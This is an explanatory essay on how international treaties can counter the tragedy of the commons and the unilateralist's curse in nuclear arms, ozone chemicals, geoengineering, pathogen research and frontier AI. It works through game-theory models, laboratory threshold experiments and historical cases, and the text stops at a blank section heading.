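# How international agreements can prevent the tragedy of the commons and the unilateralist's curse in dangerous technologies

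## What are the two failures these agreements are meant to prevent?

International agreements on dangerous technologies are promises between governments to limit what they and the companies and laboratories under their laws may build, release or use. Governments have made such agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Some researchers and politicians now want them for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and for solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight into space. In all these fields, a few actors make decisions that put everybody at risk. The tragedy of the commons and the unilateralist's curse are two models of how such decisions go wrong.

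Suppose two rival powers are each trying to build an AI system far more capable than any human. Both governments think the project is unsafe because nobody knows how to control such a system, but both also expect the winner to dominate the loser. If one side stops and the other carries on, the side that stopped still faces the danger and also loses the race, so neither stops. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an economic model of this race, shows that the danger can have no effect on either side's decision, because a catastrophe that harms everyone would harm the loser of the race as much as the winner.

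*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the earth by emitting sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the planet's average temperature drops by almost 1°. If the nineteen were right, a well-meaning nation has caused the world a harm that the others foresaw.

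### Private gain and honest error

The two powers are in a tragedy of the commons, a situation in which each actor gains by adding to a shared harm, so all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The name comes from *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), in which herdsmen ruin an open pasture because the owner of an extra animal keeps all the profit and bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Economists call the damage that falls on the other herdsmen an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than the one who causes it.

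The twenty nations face the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step on its own judgment, the group tends to take it too often. Everyone's estimate of a new technology contains some error, and the actor with the most optimistic estimate is the one who acts. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues stress that self-interest plays no part, since all the actors in their model want only the common good.

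The two failures also usually differ in how many actors it takes to cause the harm. An article in the journal *Angle* contrasts the commons with a "wildfire". Climate change is a commons problem, and if New Zealand alone refused to cut its emissions, the other countries could still succeed. A wildfire needs only one dropped match, so even one defector is too many. The number of actors is a less reliable way to tell the two failures apart than motive, though. In the race between the two powers, the motive is private gain, as on Hardin's pasture, yet a single reckless power could cause the catastrophe by itself.

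The two failures need different remedies because they have different causes. A herdsman who overgrazes may already understand the damage, and explaining it will not stop him. He needs different incentives, which Hardin called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" and illustrated with taxes and parking meters. A nation that sincerely misjudges the effects of aerosols needs to hear the evidence and reasoning of the other nineteen, and to let the group decide. Penalties would restrain it too, but a penalty heavy enough to deter every well-meaning actor would also prevent steps that are worth taking.

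### Two tests

Real cases seldom come with a label, but two questions help to sort them.

If all actors agreed on the facts, a pure case of the unilateralist's curse would disappear, but a pure tragedy of the commons would not. Twenty nations with the same estimate would all act or all hold back. They could still all be wrong, but no more often than a single decision-maker with the same evidence. Agreement wouldn't help the herdsmen in the commons, because they never disagreed. The facts that actors would need to agree on include how much good and harm the step would do on balance, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree about a project's value after thorough briefing and joint discussion.

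The tragedy of the commons would end if all actors had the same interests, but the unilateralist's curse would not. Having the same interests here means that each actor counts harm to the others as harm to itself. Merely similar interests would not help, because Hardin's herdsmen all want more cattle of their own, and this leads them to overgraze. A herdsman who felt the whole loss of grazing would not add the extra animal. The curse would remain because the actors it affects already share their interests.

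Some problems would remain after either change alone. In those cases both failures, or something close to both, are present, and an agreement that addresses only one leaves the other in place.

| Technology | Would agreement on the facts end the problem? | Would shared interests end it? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms | No: each state still fears its rivals | Mostly, though one holder of a secret could still misjudge and reveal it | Mainly tragedy |
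| Ozone-depleting chemicals | No: the producer keeps the profit and the world shares the damage | Yes, almost entirely | Tragedy |
| Solar geoengineering | No: states would want different temperatures | No: one state could misjudge the effects | Curse, plus a conflict of interests |
| Dangerous pathogen research | In part: rewards for publishing first would remain | No: one laboratory could misjudge the risk | Mainly curse |
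| Frontier AI (the most capable systems) | Probably not, though scholars dispute this | No: the least cautious developer could decide for all | Both |

Ozone depletion is a clear example of the tragedy of the commons. Emissions from many factories gradually damage the layer that screens out ultraviolet light, and one small producer's mistake does little harm. A government can accept all the science and still prefer that other countries bear the cost of switching to substitutes. Such a government would be a free rider, meaning that it benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself.

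Nuclear arms look similar at first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis's classic account, in which one state's defensive preparations threaten its neighbours, who arm in turn until all are less secure. Uncertainty about intentions drives this process, which exposes a limit of the first test, since states may agree entirely on what a warhead does and still not know what the other side plans to do with it. But nuclear knowledge has been open to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues recount that until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, and each had chosen to keep it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They needed nobody's consent, and whether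 they were wrong is still open to argument.

Pathogen research, by contrast, is closer to the unilateralist's curse. It is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States modified the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could pass between mammals. The work showed how few mutations this took, which helps people prepare for pandemics, but many people feared that the details would also help someone make a deadly pathogen. *Angle* observes that one laboratory and one journal are enough to make such results available to everyone. (Later work found that the changes were specific to the laboratory strain.) Joint deliberation helps with this kind of disagreement. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety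 together. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar settled on guidelines in February 1975. However, honours go to whoever publishes first, which gives researchers a private reason to continue even when everyone agrees about the danger.

Solar geoengineering is a less clear example of the unilateralist's curse than it first appeared, because the earlier figure of twenty capable states is probably too high. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) examines what it would take to cool the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century. It finds that this would require a fleet of a hundred or more special high-altitude aircraft, which about ten states could develop, and that only the United States and China could carry out the programme against strong opposition. Harvard's Salata Institute reports a similar conclusion in *Who could afford to geoengineer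 the planet?* (2026), that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the global temperature. The curse is weaker when fewer states can act independently, at least for a programme on that scale, which Horton and colleagues regard as extreme.

The conflict of interests is harder to resolve by argument. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) describes the worry about a free driver, the actor that wants the most of a cheap intervention and so sets its level for everyone. A country that faces hurricanes every year might want far more cooling than its neighbours do, even if both sides understand the science correctly. This is not strictly a tragedy of the commons, because the free driver may gain while others lose, but it is similar in that better evidence would not solve it. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) adds that governments and companies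 increasingly seem to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage.

A little evidence on how negotiations might go comes from three crisis simulations that the British research funder ARIA paid for, in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other actors. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), none of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing aerosol injection, and competition and sovereignty drove the talks more than concern for the climate. That fits the "no" in the table, but the test is weak because the players also disagreed about the facts. Misinformation spread, and they often overlooked the scientists in the room. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, a guide for general readers, presents the danger as smaller, because a state that acted alone would face sanctions or worse at once, while the benefits would take years to arrive and would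 go to the whole world.

Frontier AI is the strongest candidate for both failures. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would push both to cut corners on safety, which is the commons problem. They also expect even responsible developers to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome, which is the unilateralist's curse. They doubt that the race is fully under way. In their reading, China does not yet behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, though it might start if it came to believe that the United States was racing.

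The table's entries on AI and the facts are hedged because the structure of the race is disputed. Many people treat it as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call it a trust dilemma instead. They argue that superintelligence is so dangerous, even to the state that builds it, that each side would rather hold back if the other does too. If they are right, agreement about the danger would remove much of the obstacle to restraint, leaving each side's doubt about the other. But a government that thinks it could win the race and keep control of the result will not share this view, and restraint would not be its best choice however much it trusted the other side.

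### Why national law is not enough

Within one country, law can address both failures. A legislature can tax or forbid the harmful activity, and it can move the decision from individual laboratories to a regulator. But each country sets its own laws. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, relying on national laws where no international law applies creates a new unilateralist situation between nations, in which the nation with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

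A 2020 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) in 37 countries. If each country had required a licence for such work, the number of independent judgments would have fallen from 72 to 37. That would be an improvement, possibly a large one if regulators judge better than developers, but the most permissive of the 37 governments would still decide for the rest. Researchers may even move there to avoid strict laws elsewhere.

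The commons problem also arises between states. A state that restrains its own firms bears the full loss of business or military strength, but shares the added safety with every other state. Opponents of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, already argue that rules would let competitors get ahead.

### What a treaty can and cannot do

Governments that want to bind one another usually turn to a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, in force since 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever name the document bears. Signing one is often only a first step. Many treaties also require ratification, the formal act by which a state gives its consent to be bound, and in the meantime a signatory must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.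 A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect, as the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms* explains. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

A state becomes a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it. A treaty places no duties on other states, called third states, without their consent. This matters a great deal for the unilateralist's curse, because one state outside the treaty can be enough to cause the harm. The convention also lets a party withdraw, either on the treaty's own terms or at any time if all the parties agree.

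Monitoring means gathering information on what states do after they join an agreement, for example by photographing missile bases from satellites. Verification means judging from that information whether they are keeping their commitments. Even good monitoring can leave compliance in doubt, especially with dual-use technology, where the same laboratory or data centre may serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose.

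If verification shows that a party has cheated, no world government can step in to enforce the agreement. States are legally equal and independent, and none has to accept a treaty it dislikes. The United Nations Security Council comes closest to an authority over them, but any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its substantive decisions. Each of the five can therefore act as a spoiler, an actor that can single-handedly block a step that needs everyone's consent, and all five have nuclear weapons. An agreement to restrain such states has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to join and comply.

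## Why do states race ahead when all would gain from restraint?

A self-enforcing agreement has to outweigh whatever made its parties race before they signed. In the tragedy of the commons, they race because each makes the same simple calculation and reaches the same answer. Hardin's first example was the nuclear arms race. His 1968 essay opens by quoting J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, who had concluded that both sides were gaining military power while losing security, and that looking to science and technology alone would make this worse. Hardin took from them the idea of a problem with no technical solution and used the example of a shared pasture to explain how such a problem arises.

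### The herdsman's calculation

A shared pasture can work well for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small. Once life becomes stable, the herds grow to the limit of what the land can feed. Each herdsman then considers adding one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds, which Hardin counts as nearly +1, but bear only a share of the damage to the pasture, which Hardin counts as a fraction of −1. He gains overall, so he adds the animal. He and all the other herdsmen repeat this calculation for each further animal.

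Hardin's figures need a small correction. An animal that earns 1 and destroys 1 leaves the herdsmen as a group no worse off, so the damage has to exceed the gain for there to be a tragedy. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 3 of damage, which all ten share equally. The owner bears 0.3 of the damage and comes out 0.7 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each earns 1 and loses 3, which leaves him 2 worse off. But a herdsman who holds back while the other nine add one is 2.7 worse off.

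Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience, because the herdsman who listens to them gives up income to those who don't. That is why he preferred mutual coercion, with the consent of most of the people affected. People grumble about compulsory taxes, he wrote, but accept them because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience. (His real subject was population growth, and the freedom he most wanted to restrict was the freedom to have children.)

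Beryl Crowe replied in 1969 that this remedy rests on three assumptions: that people can agree on how to weigh one good against another, that coercion will work once agreed, and that the officials in charge will keep protecting the commons. Crowe doubted all three even within the United States, where regulators often end up serving the industries they regulate. The assumptions are even weaker between states, because a majority of governments cannot tax the minority, and the governments that most need restraining are often the strongest.

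### What works in villages

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom objected that many communities avoid ruin without coercion from above. She and others studied fisheries, forests, water supplies and grazing lands whose users had made their own rules, and compared the successes with the failures. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), also describes experiments in which people harvest from a common pool. Letting the players talk reduces overharvesting even if they cannot enforce their promises, although standard game theory predicts that such talk will make no difference.

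Elinor Ostrom drew eight design principles from her comparisons. Successful communities set clear boundaries around the resource and its users, and they fit their rules to local conditions. Most users have a say in the rules. Monitors answer to the users, penalties start small and rise with repeated offences, and disputes are easy to settle. Outside authorities let the community govern itself, and larger systems are built in layers from small organisations.

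In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asks how many of these principles carry over to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. He rejects only the one about boundaries outright, since nobody can fence off the climate. He thinks fitting rules to local conditions might carry over, and the other six do, but with serious difficulties. For example, authority to impose penalties is limited because damage to a global commons falls mostly on other countries or later generations, whereas villagers who overuse a forest lose it themselves.

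The communities in these studies had between tens and a few thousand users, so the number of states is not the main obstacle. There are about 200, and far fewer can build any given dangerous technology. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, a 1996 paper by Michael McGinnis and Ostrom, argues that the underlying logic is similar at both scales. But the villagers shared a culture, which states do not, and they could learn from mistakes because a forest grows back within a lifetime. Stern adds four principles to make up for some of these differences, including investing in science and planning from the start to revise the rules, but such a plan does not help if the first mistake is irreversible.

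The villagers could also punish one another without losing more than they were willing to lose. Whether states can do the same depends on how much they would lose by punishing each other, which can be worked out.

### How large a treaty can grow

The economist Scott Barrett set out to explain why some treaties attract nearly every country while others cannot hold even a handful. His *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997) models the problem as a prisoners' dilemma among any number of identical countries. Each country either cooperates, by restraining itself, or defects. When z countries cooperate, a defector earns bz and a cooperator earns −c + dz, where c is the cost of restraint, b is a defector's gain from each cooperating country, and d is a cooperator's gain from each.

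With 20 countries, b = d = 1 and c = 2.5, a country that cooperates gives up 2.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. So it has a net loss of 1.5 whatever the others do, even though its cooperation raises the world's total by 17.5.

| Countries cooperating | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Total for all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 35 |
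| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 70 |
| 20 | 17.5 | – | 350 |

If every country decides alone, none cooperates. A treaty changes this because its members decide together. Three members would each gain 0.5 by cooperating, so they cooperate, but two would each lose 0.5, so a treaty between two achieves nothing. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cooperating and the country that left gains 0 instead of 0.5, so no member has a reason to leave.

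A treaty with four members is unstable. Each member knows that if it left, the other three would keep cooperating, because three are enough for cooperation to benefit them. It would earn 3 by leaving instead of 1.5 by staying, so it leaves. The treaty therefore settles at three members, or in general at the smallest whole number above c/d. The three members earn 0.5 each and the 17 free riders earn 3 each, for a total of 52.5, or 15 percent of the 350 that full cooperation would bring.

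States deal with one another year after year, and in many repeated games the threat of future punishment sustains cooperation. All the players promise to cooperate until somebody defects and to defect forever afterwards, and if they believe the threat, nobody defects. Barrett objects that governments can always renegotiate. Suppose one of the 20 countries cheats for a year and then returns to cooperation. The other 19 earn 1 each for as long as they punish it by defecting, but 17.5 each if they forgive it. They will forgive it, and a country that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. The threat would be believable if the world had only three countries, which is again the limit, because the punishers would earn 1 each by defecting and 0.5 each under full cooperation.

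Raising the cost of restraint makes the treaty larger. If c is 19.5, countries gain from cooperating only when all 20 take part. The treaty would collapse if any country left, so all 20 join and stay. But each gains only 0.5, for a total of 10 instead of 350. Barrett finds that without outside help, a treaty can include every country mainly when it achieves little.

"Little" here means little beyond what the countries would have done anyway. Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, and it has done a great deal of good. Barrett argues that it fits his theory, because a ban was worth so much more than it cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country adopted it. The difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to states outside the treaty, which the protocol addressed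 with payments and trade restrictions.

He also applied the model to a dispute over why states comply with treaties. Chayes and Chayes had argued that states generally keep their agreements because of international norms, and that sanctions matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states comply so well because their treaties require so little of them. Barrett assumes for the sake of argument that every state keeps every promise. The treaty in the example above still has only three members, because states remain free not to join.

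The model ignores that countries differ in size and in what they stand to lose, and that they can restrain themselves by degrees. Its only punishment is to stop cooperating, which also hurts the punishers, though Barrett points out that trade restrictions can give countries other options. With only two countries, the treaty always holds in the model because either one's departure ends it. This does not settle whether a treaty between the United States and China would hold, because the model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does and that restraint is a pure public good, with no prize for whoever gets ahead.

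### When the winner takes a prize

The first state to develop a decisive military technology might come to dominate the others, whereas a free rider on the ozone treaty only saves money. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing for such a technology. Each state has some research capability and chooses how much of it to devote to safety, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its performance in the race falls by the same amount.

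The winner then uses the technology, and its chance of success equals its safety level. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to both states. If the rival wins and succeeds, the loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0.9, losing to a successful rival is worth 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. The last parameter is decisiveness, which is how reliably the better performer wins. When it is low, luck plays a large part.

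The simplest case is a race in which the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is 0.45 ahead and enmity is 0.9. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard loses, it can expect a payoff of (1 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.05, so it would rather win with any safety level above 0.05. To beat a rival willing to go that low, the leader can exceed the rival's safety level by at most its 0.45 lead, which limits it to 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.09, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. With the original lead and an enmity of only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 10 percent.

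These percentages illustrate how a race can be dangerous without either state being careless or ignorant. They are not forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on such a scale. Both states understand the danger perfectly and still accept it, because losing the race is nearly as bad for them as a disaster. An agreement that made losing less painful, for instance by sharing the benefits of the technology, would reduce the danger even if the race continued.

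Knowing about a rival's progress can make a race either safer or more dangerous. In an earlier model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) assumed that the better performer always wins, and found that when enmity is high, a race is more dangerous if the two sides know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same when decisiveness is high, but the opposite when luck matters more. States that discover a wide gap take fewer risks, because cutting corners would change little, while states that discover they are nearly level sacrifice safety to get ahead. In one of their worked cases, openness makes the race safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. At that threshold, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time.

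The Cold War missile race, one of their historical cases, illustrates these forces. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when it learned that it was in fact ahead, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

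The race for the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States spent heavily on the project. It carried out the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. Fear of a German bomb drove much of the haste. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

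Such cases illustrate the model but do not test it. A missile build-up, for example, is largely a contest in numbers, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race for a new technology. Close races are also not the most dangerous in every model. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a wide gap between rivals is more dangerous than a narrow one when enmity is high.

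In the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. An extension that matters particularly for AI accounts for the risky tests that both sides run along the way in practice. Safety then becomes a public good, and each side leaves part of the work to the other. When neither state knows its own capability, their efforts count equally, and enmity is 0.9, each may put in only 55 percent as much safety as in the basic model.

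### Which game is the AI race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In a similar vein, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two states. That would be false by definition in a prisoners' dilemma played once, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It can be true in a coordination game, where each side does best by matching the other, so both restraint and racing can sustain themselves.

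The two views differ on how likely a superintelligence is to be safe, as a simple example shows. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 0.6, sole possession of a safe superintelligence at 1, a rival's possession of one at 0.1, and a catastrophe at 0. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning, but haste makes the result less safe. A confident government puts the chance of a safe result at 80 percent if either side builds the system alone and 60 percent if both race. A worried government puts these chances at 40 and 30 percent.

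| Rival's choice | Own choice | Value to a confident government | Value to a worried government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Holds back | Race | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Races | Hold back | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Races | Race | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The confident government is in a prisoners' dilemma, while the worried one is in a coordination game and will hold back if it thinks there is at least a 40 percent chance that its rival will too. The two governments want the same things and differ only in how dangerous they think the technology is. A third government might expect to win the race nine times out of ten, with an 80 percent chance of success. Racing would be worth about 0.73 to it, which is more than mutual restraint, so it would have no reason to sign a treaty that offered only mutual restraint.

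So the dispute is more about the size of the danger, the value of winning and the odds than about game theory. Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds for two worried governments that have some trust in each other, and fails if either is confident. Worried governments mainly need an agreement to assure them that the other side is holding back, while confident ones need penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs, or evidence that changes their minds about the risk.

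*The Tragedy of Productivity* disagrees with Martin and Kelly, and tries to measure how hard the problem is. Ali Dasdan lists five conditions for a tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a payoff that favours defection whatever the others do, a joint loss when everybody defects, and obstacles to enforcement. He grades each condition as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). The "Tragedy Index" is the fifth root of the product of these grades. Transformative AI, with two conditions graded high and three extreme, scores 3,981. Nuclear arms, climate change and bank runs score 1,000 each.

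This gap is a factor of four, not the "orders of magnitude" the paper describes. It also comes entirely from grades the author assigned by judgement. If he had graded AI's three extremes as high, AI would have scored 1,000 as well. Bank runs are an awkward case for the index. The paper notes that deposit insurance has largely ended them for insured savers, so a score of 1,000 evidently doesn't distinguish a solvable problem from an unsolved one.

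The index also can't help decide which game the AI race is, because it is built on the assumption that each party always does better by defecting. That assumption fails for a bank run. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank does best to leave hers there too, so a run is a coordination failure, not a prisoners' dilemma. The five conditions are a useful checklist of what an agreement might change, but the final score is one informed person's opinion of how the cases rank.

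### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

If the danger itself can turn a prisoners' dilemma into a coordination game, fear might restrain states without enforcement. Economists and psychologists have tested this idea in laboratory games modelled on climate change. Players pay into a common fund, and if the fund falls short of a threshold, everybody loses most of their money.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran with 50 groups of ten people. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. The players first exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges, then chose once how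 many chips to buy. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it lay in a range around 150, with every value in the range equally likely.

| What the players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

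The prices in the game explain why cooperation collapsed so suddenly. When the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range cut the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point. For a player who cared only about average earnings, that reduction was worth €0.15. Adding the €0.05 that every chip paid brought the total to €0.20. An expensive chip cost €1, so it wasn't worth buying for the individual, although it was worth €2 to the ten players together. With a range of 140 to 160, the chip was worth €0.80 to its buyer, still less than it cost. With a range of 145 to 155, it was worth €1.55, more than it cost, so the game changed from a prisoners' dilemma to a coordination game somewhere between those two ranges.

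Real negotiators choose repeatedly and may learn more along the way. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore ran a longer game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in 40 groups of six. Each player began with $40 and could pay $0, $2 or $4 into the common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, each player lost 90 percent of what they had left. Ten groups knew the threshold was $120, while the other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, twenty of these thirty groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range, to $84–$156 for ten groups and to $108–$132 for the other ten.

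| What the players knew about the threshold | Average total paid in | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–$240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0–$240, then $84–$156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–$240, then $108–$132 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning made no significant difference. The precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It also seemed to raise the probability of avoiding catastrophe, from 42 to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per condition, that difference could easily be due to chance. Barrett and Dannenberg's comparable figure rose more, from about zero with the widest range to 75 percent with the narrowest. Their players had the precise information from the beginning, and their narrowest range was tighter.

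Even with the precise warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 ($22 a player) that would have guaranteed safety. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left an even chance of disaster. Uncertainty also made promises less reliable. Players paid roughly what they had pledged when the threshold was known, but when it was vague, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged.

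These findings bear on "red lines" for AI, limits that no developer may cross. If scientists could say almost exactly where the danger begins, fear of it might hold governments back with little other enforcement. Scientists are nowhere near that point, because AI doesn't even have an agreed scale on which to mark the danger. The vaguer of the two warnings changed little, even though it placed the threshold to within 30 percent. A vague threat still has some value. In earlier work cited by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

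Negotiators can respond by setting a clear, precise limit, such as a ceiling on computing power, well below the point where they suspect the danger starts. But a state that slightly exceeds this limit will probably suffer no harm, so the parties have to enforce it rather than rely on fear of catastrophe. For climate change, Hurlstone and colleagues likewise recommend penalties that countries impose themselves, such as tariffs. The experiments also suggest that governments will be tempted to set the limit at their best guess of where the danger begins, with no margin for error.

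Cooperation is easier in the laboratory games than in an AI race. Players who held out while the others paid saved their own money but won no additional prize. Only the group's total counted, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one. In an AI race, if a single developer can cross the threshold for everyone, extra caution by the others cannot make up for it.

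## How can actors who all mean well still do too much?

A developer may cross a threshold that is dangerous for everyone because it is greedy or afraid of a rival, or because it looked honestly at the evidence and concluded that the step was safe. Bostrom and colleagues built a model without greed or fear, in which harmful steps still happen far more often than any of the actors would want.

### Why the most optimistic actor decides

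Suppose that N actors can each take the same step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The step has a true value to the world, V*, which is the same whoever takes it. V* is positive if the step does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent of one another. Each actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero.

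Now suppose the step is harmful, with V* = −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if its error is larger than +1. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, a single actor holds back with probability F(−V*), which here is F(1), or 84.1 percent. Since the errors are independent, all N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 1 − F(−V*)^N. For two actors this is 1 − 0.8413², or 29.2 percent.

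| Actors able to act | Slightly harmful step (V* = −0.5) | Harmful step (V* = −1) | Very harmful step (V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

(Bostrom and colleagues write that the chance for V* = −1 passes 50 percent at four actors. Their formula puts it just short of that, so it takes a fifth.)

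The bottom row has more actors than the top row, but each is just as careful and none leans towards optimism. Adding actors does not cause the same problem when the step is good. If V* is +1, five actors miss the opportunity only when all five underestimate its value by more than 1, which happens about once in 10,000 times.

The low probabilities in the last column assume that the typical error stays the same size while the harm doubles. The probabilities depend only on the ratio between the two, so if the errors also double, at least one of five actors takes the very harmful step 57.8 percent of the time. Errors are likely to grow with the harm in this way when a technology is new and nobody understands it.

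Economists already knew of a similar problem in auctions, which they call the winner's curse. Every bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins, so the winner often pays too much. With the errors assumed above, the highest of five estimates is on average 1.16 above the truth, and the highest of twenty is 1.87 above it. The average of the estimates gets closer to the truth as the group grows, so a group that acts on its highest estimate loses the accuracy it could gain from having more members.

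Real actors' errors are rarely independent, because governments read the same studies and hire scientists with the same training. Suppose that half the variance of each error comes from a source that all the actors share. At least one of five actors then takes the harmful step about 41 percent of the time instead of 58, and at least one of twenty does so about 65 percent of the time instead of 97. If they shared all their errors, the number of actors would make no difference. But actors cannot correct a mistake they all share by consulting one another. Errors may also be biased in one direction. In an earlier version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, point out that optimism bias can lead even a single actor to take a harmful step, which is a separate problem from the curse. Pessimism bias can offset the curse for a while, but if large errors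 remain possible, adding actors eventually outweighs this bias.

### One pessimist can block a good step

The same arithmetic works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent. If V* is +1 and any of five actors can block the step, each has a 15.9 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 57.8 percent. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, whom the underworld would have released if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. A single signatory can likewise block a treaty that enters into force only when all its signatories ratify it.

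Vetoes in the UN Security Council only partly fit the pattern. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would set back peace talks, which is a claim about the common good. National interest could also explain the veto, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive was behind it. Requiring unanimity does not solve the unilateralist's curse, because with five actors it makes the harmful step almost impossible but also blocks the good one more than half the time.

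### From rabbits to the atomic bomb

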